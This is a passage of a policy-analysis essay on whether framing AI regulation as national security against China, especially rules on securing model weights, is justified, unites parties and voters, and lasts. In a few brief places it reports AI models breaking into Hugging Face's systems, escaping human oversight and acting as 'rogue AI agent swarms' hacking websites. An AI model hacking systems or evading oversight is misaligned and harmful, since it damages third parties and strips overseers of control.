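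Abiri finds this reasoning throughout Washington. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style rules. In submissions to the White House in 2025, OpenAI warned that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Abiri sees a weaker version of this reasoning in Beijing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

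For the sacrifice to make sense, Abiri argues, three things must all be true. He doubts each of them.

- **The lead lasts.** On a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.
- **Rules slow developers a great deal.** Abiri points to a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision, which cut the time needed for authorization by 40 percent. He concedes that badly designed rules do cause delay, and cites American banking rules that cost the industry over $50 billion a year.
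- **Getting there first adds more security than haste takes away.** Abiri expects hurried development to make cyberattacks easier in the near term and biological weapons easier later, and eventually to produce systems that nobody controls.

The evidence on the US lead over China in AI is good but old, and leaderboard scores do not show how many months ahead the US is. In October 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan still estimated that China was six to 12 months behind. That is a short lead, as Abiri would expect, but a few months could matter greatly if AI speeds up the development of better AI.

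His evidence on delay is mixed. To show that China regulates its AI companies, he notes that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed its security. This counters the claim that only American companies face rules, but it also shows that a rule delayed a developer by about as long as the whole American lead.

A duty to protect weights is an awkward case for this argument, because it is a regulation that someone who cares only about the race could support. Abiri lists leaked weights and a 2023 breach at OpenAI among the reasons that leads disappear. A believer in the race could reply that better security would make the lead last longer, and Abiri could answer that cheaper training, published research and job changes would erode it anyway. Both are probably right, since security blocks only some of the ways knowledge spreads.

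Supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Although this argument was common among leaders, the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the ban. Companies also have commercial reasons to oppose regulation, and they would probably have found another argument without China.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

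Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Like Abiri, they think talk of an arms race makes the country less secure. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), is about the military's use of AI, and they object to who sets the standards.

They begin with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, held that experts should estimate risks and that society should decide how much risk to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the ordinary risks of daily life. Engineers could then try to prove that a particular reactor met the limit. No public body has set a comparable limit for AI, and the rest of the argument follows from that gap:

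1. AI companies and groups concerned with AI safety step in and propose their own tests. They justify fast adoption by pointing to China and to what Khlaaf and Myers West consider speculative risks of human extinction.
2. They borrow engineers' terms and loosen the meaning. A "safety case", for example, is a documented argument that one system is acceptably safe for one use. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the term for something that helps to set targets and reduce risk.
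3. General tests of what a model can do replace tests of whether it works reliably in a specific military task.
4. The armed forces adopt models that only appear to meet their standards. Commercial models also give attackers new ways in, for instance through tampered training data.
5. Lower military standards spread to civilian uses such as policing and energy.

Khlaaf and Myers West therefore want more security than the government now requires. They would probably welcome Section 1513's security standards for Pentagon contractors but dislike its clause on weighing security against speed, which lets the Secretary of Defense decide how much risk is acceptable.

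The history that Khlaaf and Myers West recount is the best reply to their argument. Americans set strict nuclear safety limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not have to weaken standards. In their account, what mattered was that elected representatives and regulators made the decisions. This supports their case for public standards more than a case against mentioning China.

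Critics who call the risks from AI's own behavior speculative have a weaker case now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face's systems, as they did in 2026. Abiri, who also objects to the national security framing, takes such risks seriously and makes them central to his argument, so critics of the framing can disagree completely about what AI might do.

### What official documents say about safety

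If the security framing had taken over American policy, it should show in official documents. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China for 2023 to 2025. It records which terms appear together within a 15-word window and draws a network for each place, with terms as points and frequent pairings as links.

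Each pair of terms a and b gets a score, where p is the share of windows that contain a term or both terms:

score = log[p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −log p(a and b)

A score of 0 means that the terms meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together.

| Texts | Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Robustness; reliability | 0.38; 0.34 |
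| European Union | Health; security | 0.52; 0.32 |
| China (one word covers safety and security) | Stability; testing | 0.24; 0.23 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. Europeans regulate AI as a product that needs a certificate, Americans as an engineering system whose risks each sector manages, and the Chinese as part of social order. In the American term network, the most influential terms included education, employment and finance, and "security" had only a weak link to "safety" (0.15). On its face, this is evidence against the idea that foreign threats have displaced all other concerns in American policy.

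However, this evidence is thin. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 American windows. Because each window is 15 words long and moves one word at a time, a single mention is counted exactly 15 times, so the main American finding seems to rest on one mention of each word. Working backwards from the published scores gives only about 2,000 windows for all the American texts, against about 7,400 for the European ones. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded in 2025.

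Larger samples would not solve every problem. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts record what governments intend to do, which may differ from what they do. Counting words also cannot show why a legislator voted for a bill, or which rules people didn't propose because they expected to be accused of helping China.

### Secrecy and state power over private research

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argued that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organizations and the trust that rivals need to cooperate. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons for the failure of the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The philosopher Toby Ord stressed that Soviet spies got through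 the Manhattan Project's defenses, and he expects important AI ideas to leak even under similar security.

Khlaaf and Myers West add a more immediate worry, that outsiders have little chance of finding flaws because companies keep their models' details private and the armed forces classify how they use them. Others, such as Heath in Just Security and the group Protect Democracy, object to the power that secrecy and presidential discretion give officials.

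The best reply to the secrecy objection is that a company can lock down its weights and still let its researchers talk and publish. Protecting design secrets, however, means limiting what colleagues can tell each other. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a duty to protect weights but much stronger against proposals to guard every important insight. Harrigan's amendment to the defense bill covers both weights and insights.

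The worry about state power is partly an argument for legislation. A published standard, with inspections and a right to appeal, would give officials less discretion than unpublished tests and informal requests do now. It would still give them a permanent role inside private laboratories, which some critics would object to under any government.

### Suspicion of foreign-born researchers

Warnings about Chinese spies can lead to suspicion of Chinese colleagues. None of the critics above makes this objection to weight security, but Asian American civil rights groups made it about the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that the department ended in 2022.

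A large part of the field could be affected. Abiri cites research finding that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. He uses the figure to show how knowledge spreads between countries. It covers the whole field, so the share in American companies may differ.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them with Chinese degrees, and that two of those 400 would steal for Beijing. Excluding all 400 would stop the two, but the company would also lose 398 honest researchers, some of whom might go to work for a Chinese competitor. The exclusion would not stop a thief from any other background.

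The case of Linwei Ding supports both sides of this argument. Companies would be foolish to ignore insiders like him, but officials had described him as acting for the Chinese government before a judge found too little evidence that he was.

Supporters of strong security can reply that the most useful controls do not depend on nationality. A company can limit how many people have access to the weights, require two people to approve any copy, and record every transfer. These measures work equally well against a Chinese agent and a bribed American employee. Security clearances are harder to defend because investigators look at foreign relatives and contacts. The objection is therefore strongest against proposals that would make AI laboratories resemble classified facilities.

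### Models whose weights are public by design

Technology companies have organized most effectively around open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 they published an open letter defending these models. The version in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the number had reached 235 by August 2, including OpenAI. Willison, a programmer, read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits, and thought the fear of such limits reasonable after the government's treatment of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

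Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives a full account of the letter in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The companies accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a released model and others can alter it in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need capable models to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked lawmakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful extraction.

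The main reply comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but thinks export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right points. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

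A law against theft does not have to affect open models, since a company that publishes its own weights has not had them stolen. The wording of the draft Great American AI Act helps because it would require companies to secure *unreleased* weights, so they could still release a model later. The ENFORCE Act was riskier for open models because publishing weights online could count as exporting them to every country.

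The harder problem is consistency. Supporters of weight security say that theft would be dangerous because anyone with a copy of the weights could remove the model's safeguards. The same would be true of an equally capable model whose developer published its weights. Someone who accepts the argument about theft therefore has some reason to want limits on publication too, at least for the most dangerous models. Supporters of open weights are right to notice this, even though the main distillation bills of 2026 would not restrict open weights.

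Competition with China can also favor open models. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. David Sacks has championed open weights, while other officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. On December 2, Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the industry is still worried. The Business Software Alliance told lawmakers that open models lower costs for companies in many industries.

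### Blocking other rules and failing to supply them

Critics often claim both that the security framing stops Congress from passing other AI rules and that a law against theft does nothing about discrimination, lost jobs or harm to children. The first claim is more serious and needs more proof.

Some of the support for the case against the national security framing comes from an analysis of Congress's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) concludes that talk of AI as part of the American way of life works to "foreclose opportunities for critique". Industry representatives described AI as both inevitable and so fragile that regulation might stall it, and existing harms such as energy use and discrimination received little attention. The analysis shows what people discussed, but not which bills would have passed if they had discussed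 something else.

A legal text can also block rules directly. Executive Order 14409's clause against mandatory licensing comes closest to doing so, but it limits only what officials may do under the order, so Congress can still pass a licensing law. H.R. 8283 would not prevent other AI legislation, which lawmakers from both parties have continued to propose. The wording of the other bills would be better evidence of whether they block rules than their sponsors' speeches are.

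Theft bills leave out other protections, as any narrow law does. The omission becomes a fair complaint if these bills use up scarce time, or if lawmakers treat a vote against Chinese companies as proof that they have dealt with AI. House floor time is scarce, but H.R. 8283 has been waiting for it too, so it has not obviously pushed ahead of other AI bills.

If the national security framing blocks other AI rules, critics have a reason to oppose weight security bills that rely on it. If it only leaves other issues unaddressed, they can support those bills and ask for further rules.

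Some advocates already combine the two. On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals sent a letter, published by ARI (2026), as Americans for Responsible Innovation is known, to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. They wrote that national security and the future of American communities were at stake, and asked for three things:

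- binding safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government and not by companies;
- mandatory, independent audits of models;
- a federal minimum that lets states pass stronger laws.

The letter cites national security once and does not mention China or the theft of weights. Its main evidence is a series of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and companies were not open about what happened. ARI had also lobbied for Section 1513, so the same group has used a security argument for a narrow rule on Pentagon contractors and for a much broader set of safety rules.

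The coalition's letter is a good counterexample to the claim that security language always narrows what people ask for. It is weaker evidence about what senators will accept, because advocates can ask for whatever they like. By December the main proposals in Congress gave the coalition what it wanted on state laws, though not all of them included binding federal standards. The summer's incidents and the Democrats' victory in November probably influenced those proposals at least as much as the letter did.

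## Whether the threat from China unites parties and voters

Supporters of the national security framing expect Americans who disagree about most things to agree about China. This is a case of what political scientists call the external threat hypothesis, which holds that a dangerous foreign rival makes people set aside party differences, as Americans are supposed to have done during the Cold War. Setting aside those differences could mean that Democrats and Republicans come to want the same policy towards the rival or that they come to like each other more, but a bill on AI theft needs only agreement on policy.

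### When foreign threats unite and when they divide

A careful 2021 study by a political scientist tested whether foreign threats unite the parties. Part of it used speeches in the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates, from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had set off security crises for the United States. A computer program tried to guess each speaker's party from the words used about a country. Guesses no better than chance would mean the parties talked about that country in the same way. Crises seem to have made the parties sound more alike before 1940, but that pattern faded. Since the 1970s, speeches about foreign crises have grown more partisan along with the rest of politics.

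The same study compared 1,457 Gallup surveys, taken between 1953 and 2012, with the dates of crises. The gap between the two parties' approval of the president narrowed slightly during a crisis, by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. About half of that narrowing had disappeared by the next survey, usually a week or two later.

The most relevant part is an experiment from June 2019 with 2,500 American adults. A fifth read nothing. The rest read a short report on the threat from China, including its spying and its ability to attack power grids. Half of them were told that the report came from nonpartisan experts, and half that it came from the Trump administration. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that China threatened the United States.

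Democrats and Republicans who read the experts' version gave similar ratings of the danger from China. The gap between the parties was about three times as large among people who had read nothing, and six times as large among those who read the version attributed to Trump. The Trump version made Republicans more alarmed and left Democrats' ratings unchanged. It also widened the gap over using military force against China by about nine percentage points. The experts' version brought the parties closer on how dangerous China was, but not on how to respond, which is the question that matters for legislation.

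Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, adding a version attributed to President Biden. Their text was closer to the argument about AI theft, since it included a warning that China was using its intelligence services to steal information and had become the top threat to American technological competitiveness. This time it hardly mattered who gave the warning. Both parties moved towards tougher policies by similar amounts, and all 24 estimates were in that direction. The clearest change in the gap between the parties came from Biden's version, which narrowed it by 0.24 points on a five-point scale for restricting scientific exchange with China. Trump's version may have widened the gap on military spending by 0.20 points, but that could be chance.

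The researchers' explanation is that the parties already agreed about China by 2023, so a warning from the other side no longer sounded like an attack. Reading about China did not make Democrats and Republicans like each other noticeably more in either experiment.

A warning about a foreign threat is most likely to divide people when it comes from a party leader and the parties do not yet agree on the danger. The public has heard about AI theft from both political officials and security agencies. A White House official made the accusation against Moonshot AI, while the NSA, CISA and FBI issued the September advisory on distillation. Democrats may not regard these agencies as neutral while Trump appoints their leaders.

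Competition between the parties can also produce hostility to China without uniting them. The Aspen Institute's *Countering Partisanship* (2022) describes a survey in which both Democrats and Republicans became most hostile to China when they heard that the other party's candidate was "soft on China". Both parties could therefore vote for tough bills to avoid that charge. This helps to pass sanctions, but it gives neither party a reason to accept a careful compromise that the other could call weak.

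### What Congress does with bills about China

The trend towards agreement is much clearer in Congress. Carothers and Sun, in *Why Polarization Won't Stop Washington's New Bipartisan Consensus on China*, examined 638 China-related bills introduced between 2013 and 2023. They counted a bill as bipartisan if at least 10 percent of each party's members supported it in at least one chamber. The number of such bills rose sharply from 2019, and more of them ordered agencies to act instead of just expressing a view.

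To find out why the threat from China unites the parties, Carothers and Sun read 3,860 posts about China by 63 senators. The posts multiplied around 2018 and 2019, after reports of massive theft of American intellectual property, Chinese advances in 5G networks and mass detentions in Xinjiang. Carothers and Sun conclude that a foreign threat unites the parties when it challenges American predominance as well as security. They argue that Iran threatens only security. Since Trump left the nuclear agreement, no bill demanding substantive action on Iran alone has won support from even 10 percent of each party.

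The theory fits AI well, because lawmakers describe AI development as a contest for predominance. But Carothers and Sun had only a handful of adversaries to compare and already knew which ones had produced cooperation, so their theory still needs testing on new cases.

Bipartisan support is also common among China bills that do not become law. *All Bark and No Bite?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 576 bills with China-related content between January 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 249 had sponsors from both parties, and only five had become law on their own. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024, by contrast, contained around 200 provisions related to China.

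Bipartisan cooperation on foreign policy is not unusual. Political scientist Jordan Tama collected 678 major foreign policy votes from 1991 to 2014 and reported through the Social Science Research Council that at least 90 percent of one party opposed at least 90 percent of the other in only 4 percent of them. Some of the agreement on AI theft would probably exist even if China were less of a concern.

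Kong studied 138 votes on China between 1989 and 2024 and found that the gap between the parties had shrunk significantly on national security bills but remained wide on trade and cultural exchange. The gap on weight security could be narrow or wide, because a bill against espionage looks like a national security measure but also raises the old dispute over regulating business if it sets rules for how private companies run their networks.

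Roll-call votes can also overstate unity. The 2021 study of foreign threats gives the example of two parties that cannot agree on costly action, so they pass a harmless resolution together. Similarly, some of the 43 members who backed H.R. 8283 in committee may have agreed on publishing a list but disagreed about the sanctions, which the original text made optional.

In the Niskanen Center's *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan*, William Bendix explains that members of Congress sponsor foreign policy bills according to their convictions, whichever party holds the White House, but that partisanship affects the final vote. The BLADE Act's sponsorship is therefore better evidence of what its six sponsors believe than of how all 100 senators would vote. Still, a mixed group of sponsors helps, since Dobson and Lollis (2026) cite research showing that broad coalitions ease a bill's way through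 committee and make it more likely to reach the floor.

The parties still fight even when they agree about China. The South China Morning Post's *Washington’s consensus on China rarely unites US lawmakers, research finds* describes research on how members of Congress use China to attack domestic opponents, as Democrats did under Trump and Republicans did under Biden. In July, most House Democrats voted against the defense bill despite its measures on China.

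### What voters think about protecting AI models

The poll question closest to a weight security mandate comes from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates more cautious AI development. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10 and 11. One question described a rule that would require companies developing powerful models to adopt strong cybersecurity, to keep foreign governments from obtaining their technology. It also included supporters' view that the rule protects innovation and national security, and critics' fear of costly compliance and slower development.

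Seventy percent supported the rule and 14 percent opposed it. Support was 65 percent among Democrats, 71 percent among Republicans and 74 percent among independents. Majorities in both parties therefore support a duty that Congress has not enacted. But the question did not specify a standard or include the cost of compliance. Earlier questions in the survey asked about losing control of AI, which may have made people more cautious.

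The table compares that answer with others from the survey.

| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity duty, to keep AI from foreign governments | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% | 61% | 72% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
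| Required instead of voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Mandatory safety and security measures instead of no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | 88% | 83% |

The survey included about 350 people from each party, so a party gap of less than about seven points, such as the one on the cybersecurity duty, could be due to chance. The 11-point gap on export controls is probably real.

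Republicans were as likely to support mandatory safety measures as the cybersecurity duty. The parties disagreed little, so a national security argument could do little to unite them. The argument seems mainly to affect which party supports a proposal more. Republicans lead on the proposals about adversaries and national security, and Democrats lead on most of the others.

The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports similar results from a second survey, of 1,023 likely voters on June 18. The Chip Security Act had the support of 68 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats. The gap was widest for the MATCH Act, which would press allies to copy American controls on chipmaking equipment, with 77 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats in favor. Majorities in both parties supported these bills, but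 the parties differed more over measures aimed directly at China than over an off switch.

In June 2024, most voters already worried that China would steal the most powerful AI models and wanted stricter security at AI companies, according to a poll by the same institute that TIME published. Among Republicans, 73 percent supported making it illegal to export powerful models to adversaries, as did 59 percent of Democrats.

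Many Americans don't believe the United States has the lead in AI that lawmakers warn of losing. Advocates of weight security assume this lead is what makes American models worth stealing. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults in late June, only 12 percent thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and a third were not sure. Among Democrats, 43 percent put China ahead, compared with 30 percent of Republicans.

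### Racing China or slowing down

Leaders who oppose regulation often say that it would let China win the AI race. This argument mostly fails to persuade voters, which suggests that the threat from China doesn't strongly influence them.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored stricter rules than opposed them. Change Research, which also ran the 2026 survey, found in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* that in March 2025, 62 percent wanted strict rules even if these slowed innovation, while 20 percent wanted fewer rules. However, 65 percent also thought it worthwhile to try to keep America's lead.

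Other pollsters found the same result with different wording. In a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, 80 percent would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. Nine percent preferred speed. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored careful development and two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll funded by a coalition of musicians, actors and writers, whose work AI threatens. More respondents supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology.

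These questions tend to favor caution, since few people will say they oppose it. Answers also depend heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for banning local data centers fell from 57 percent to 38 percent when the other option included AI safeguards, a larger shift than any party gap in the table. The exact percentages are therefore less informative than the agreement among pollsters with different sponsors and wordings.

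Some evidence suggests that the argument about China persuades a minority of Americans. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66 percent of Americans preferred to limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties. That support weakened when the group told people that limits might let China become the world leader, but rapid development remained a minority position.

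### Does the reason for a rule change support for it?

The effect of national security framing on support for a model weight security mandate is unknown, because no one appears to have published an experiment that tests it. Such an experiment would give randomly chosen groups the same rule with different justifications. Polls that ask about different rules cannot isolate the effect of the justification, because the rule changes along with it.

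The closest academic work on AI rules is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China. Respondents chose between packages whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature matters. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. In a separate analysis, political ideology did not affect whether people supported regulating AI. The experiment varied what the rules did, but not whether China was the reason for them.

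The 2023 experiment on threats from China is closer in one way, because it randomly varied who gave a reason that included theft of information. The measured effects on the gap between the parties were at most about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the experiment concerned foreign policy, and none of its policies set rules for how an American company protects its property.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) compares eight ways of asking voters about federal oversight, and government testing of advanced models for national security risks was the least popular. The same voters were also asked about a formal safety review before release. Republican support was almost the same for both, at 65 percent for national security testing and 66 percent for the safety review. Among Democrats, 56 percent supported the testing and 64 percent supported the review. The security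 language seems to have gained no Republican support and lost some Democratic support. But the survey wasn't designed to compare framings, and the questions also described different programs and objections, so the language may not be the cause.

Republican support for AI agreements with other countries differed widely between polls. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation in May 2026. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77 percent supported a hypothetical agreement in which Trump forced China to accept American rules on AI. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards and mentioned the objection that China would continue without restrictions. Forty-nine percent of Republicans were in favor. In a Fox News (2026) poll in May, six in ten Republicans preferred that the United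 States act on its own.

These polls used different samples and asked about different proposals, so the 28-point difference is not an effect size. Still, it suggests that the messenger could matter more to Republicans than the threat, as in the 2019 experiment. Trump's name on the proposal might have reduced support among Democrats, whom the ARI poll did not survey.

### Domestic worries and AI incidents

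Another explanation for cross-party support in 2026 has little to do with China. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill for a federal program to evaluate AI systems. When they pressed for a vote a year later, they argued in the letter Solender obtained that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites had removed any doubt about the danger.

Solender describes other bipartisan activity in the week after current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees warned about the companies' products. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus on AI and small businesses, which planned to work on a federal framework. Ted Lieu was privately urging Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan AI committee if they won the House. Solender argues that crises are among the few things that still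 bring the parties together, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

The incidents probably explain the urgency better than they explain the coalition, because Hawley and Blumenthal were already partners and most voters already agreed with them. The University of Maryland reports that 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats favored a testing requirement, and that support had barely changed since 2024. The AI Policy Institute's June poll also predates the September warnings. Politicians seem to have moved towards a position that voters had long held.

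Voters' concerns about AI are often domestic. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages on focus groups in July and August and found widespread concern about AI's effect on children's education and development. The argument that AI is dehumanizing scored well with both conservatives and liberals. The Institute for Family Studies survey *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that Trump voters in Republican states favored candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), both job losses and China divide Republican voters over Trump's AI agenda.

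Part of the public still worries about China. In the Engagious groups, conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of these men therefore supported a binding international agreement that would cover both countries.

The national security framing probably matters more to lawmakers than to voters. Among Republican voters, a cybersecurity duty and general safety measures are about equally popular, but Republican politicians treat them very differently. Every Republican who voted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed sanctions for distillation, while in December only one Republican formally backed any of the three main bills on frontier AI. The framing lets those politicians support a rule without seeming to favor regulation,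 and lets them put it in the defense bill.

The 70 percent support for a security mandate might not survive a real fight over a specific bill, because few people vote on AI and companies could erode support by campaigning against the bill. These are equally good reasons to doubt the poll figures for safety rules, so they do little to show that China is the stronger argument.

### Evidence that could settle it

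A survey experiment could show, at modest cost, whether the threat from China unites voters. Researchers could keep the AI Policy Institute's cybersecurity question, with its arguments for and against, and randomly vary the reason given for the rule: theft by China, theft by criminals, a model copying itself, or no reason. They could also vary whether Trump, a leading Democrat or career security officials proposed the rule, and add a cost in some versions to see when support falls.

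The sample would have to be large. If support is around 70 percent, researchers need about 1,300 people per version of the question for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two reasons. To detect a five-point change in the gap between the parties, they would need about 10,500 Democrats and Republicans in total, even with only two versions. Most polls on AI include between 750 and 2,700 people, so they could miss a five-point effect even if they randomized the reasons.

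The best test of whether the threat from China unites lawmakers would be a vote on an amendment limiting a security mandate to theft by foreign actors. Researchers could get partial evidence sooner by comparing the sponsors of bills that impose similar duties for different reasons.

The next Congress will provide a rougher test. If H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act do not pass by January 3, 2027, they will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections. If the threat from China unites the parties, the new versions should attract Democrats in the House, where the original bill had only Republican sponsors, and keep their Republican support in the Senate.

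## Whether rules justified by national security last

A weight security law passed in the next two years would come under a new president in January 2029. Supporters of the national security framing expect such a law to survive, because both parties worry about China and no president wants to look careless about espionage. But even without repeal, Congress could let the law expire, or officials could stop enforcing it.

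### What political scientists know about survival

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined why some reforms meant to serve the general public lasted while others were undone. He argued that passing a law settles much less than its supporters think. A reform tends to last when companies and agencies invest in the new arrangement and would lose by going back.

Airline deregulation lasted. After the 1978 law, the government closed the board that had controlled fares and routes, new airlines entered the market, and old ones reorganized their networks. The tax reform of 1986 was less durable. It removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the committees that write tax law kept the power to grant new ones, and lobbyists soon persuaded them to use it.

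Other researchers have looked for patterns across many laws. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008) used survival analysis to estimate the chance that Congress would amend a major law in a given year if it had not already done so. They found that this chance depended both on the politics of the time when the law passed and on later politics. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) found that federal domestic programs created since the early 1970s were more likely to end once the balance of parties in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them.

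An amendment is weak evidence that a rule has failed, though. A duty that applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations will probably cover the wrong models within a few years, so Congress would be neglecting it by never amending it.

Small yearly risks of repeal add up. A law with a 5 percent chance of repeal each year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.95^10). Expiry dates can be just as risky for a popular law. If Congress must renew a law every two years and each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, the law has a 59 percent chance of surviving five renewals (0.9^5).

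### What the research predicts for weight security

A duty to protect model weights would start with few organized supporters, because the benefit of preventing a theft is spread over the whole country, while the costs fall on a handful of developers who can afford good lobbyists.

The duty could create its own supporters, however. Secure data centers and isolated networks require heavy upfront spending, and a developer that has already paid for them has a reason to want its competitors to pay too. Auditors and security firms would also earn money from the rule. But slower research and tighter limits on staff would continue every year, so developers would keep asking for relief from them. Patashnik's account therefore suggests that a weight security law is more likely to be weakened through waivers and lax standards than repealed.

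On this view, a law is more likely to last if companies have to comply within a year or two, because they will have spent the money before the next change of president. If the deadlines are distant, a new president could take office before anyone has invested in complying.

The findings about party control are more encouraging, since a law with sponsors from both parties is less vulnerable to an election than one passed by a single party. But that protection comes from bipartisan support in Congress, and none of the first three federal rules on the security or export of AI models went through Congress.

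### The duty to report on weight security

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 created the first federal requirement for developers that mentioned weight security. The text published by GovInfo required companies developing the most capable models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. It did not require any particular protection. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense.

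In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, tried to make the reporting duty routine. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required quarterly reports, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal appears never to have become final.

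Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, when it had been in force for just under 15 months. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) canceled it along with 77 other executive actions. The document's opening criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, and gives no reason for canceling the AI order. A few days later, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. The accompanying fact sheet gave a better indication of his reasons, calling the Biden order "dangerous" and its requirements for companies "unnecessarily burdensome", as Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) reported.

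Biden's order also required developers to report the results of safety tests. A single revocation ended both that requirement and the one on weight security, so the national defense rationale gave the security requirement no extra protection.

A formal national security label made some difference. Trump canceled the listed orders at once, but told his national security adviser to review Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind. He also kept the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015, and wrote to the Speaker of the House in March 2025 that it remained in effect. This executive action has survived three changes of president. It costs American companies little and gives each new president the useful power to freeze the property of foreign hackers.

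### The export control on model weights

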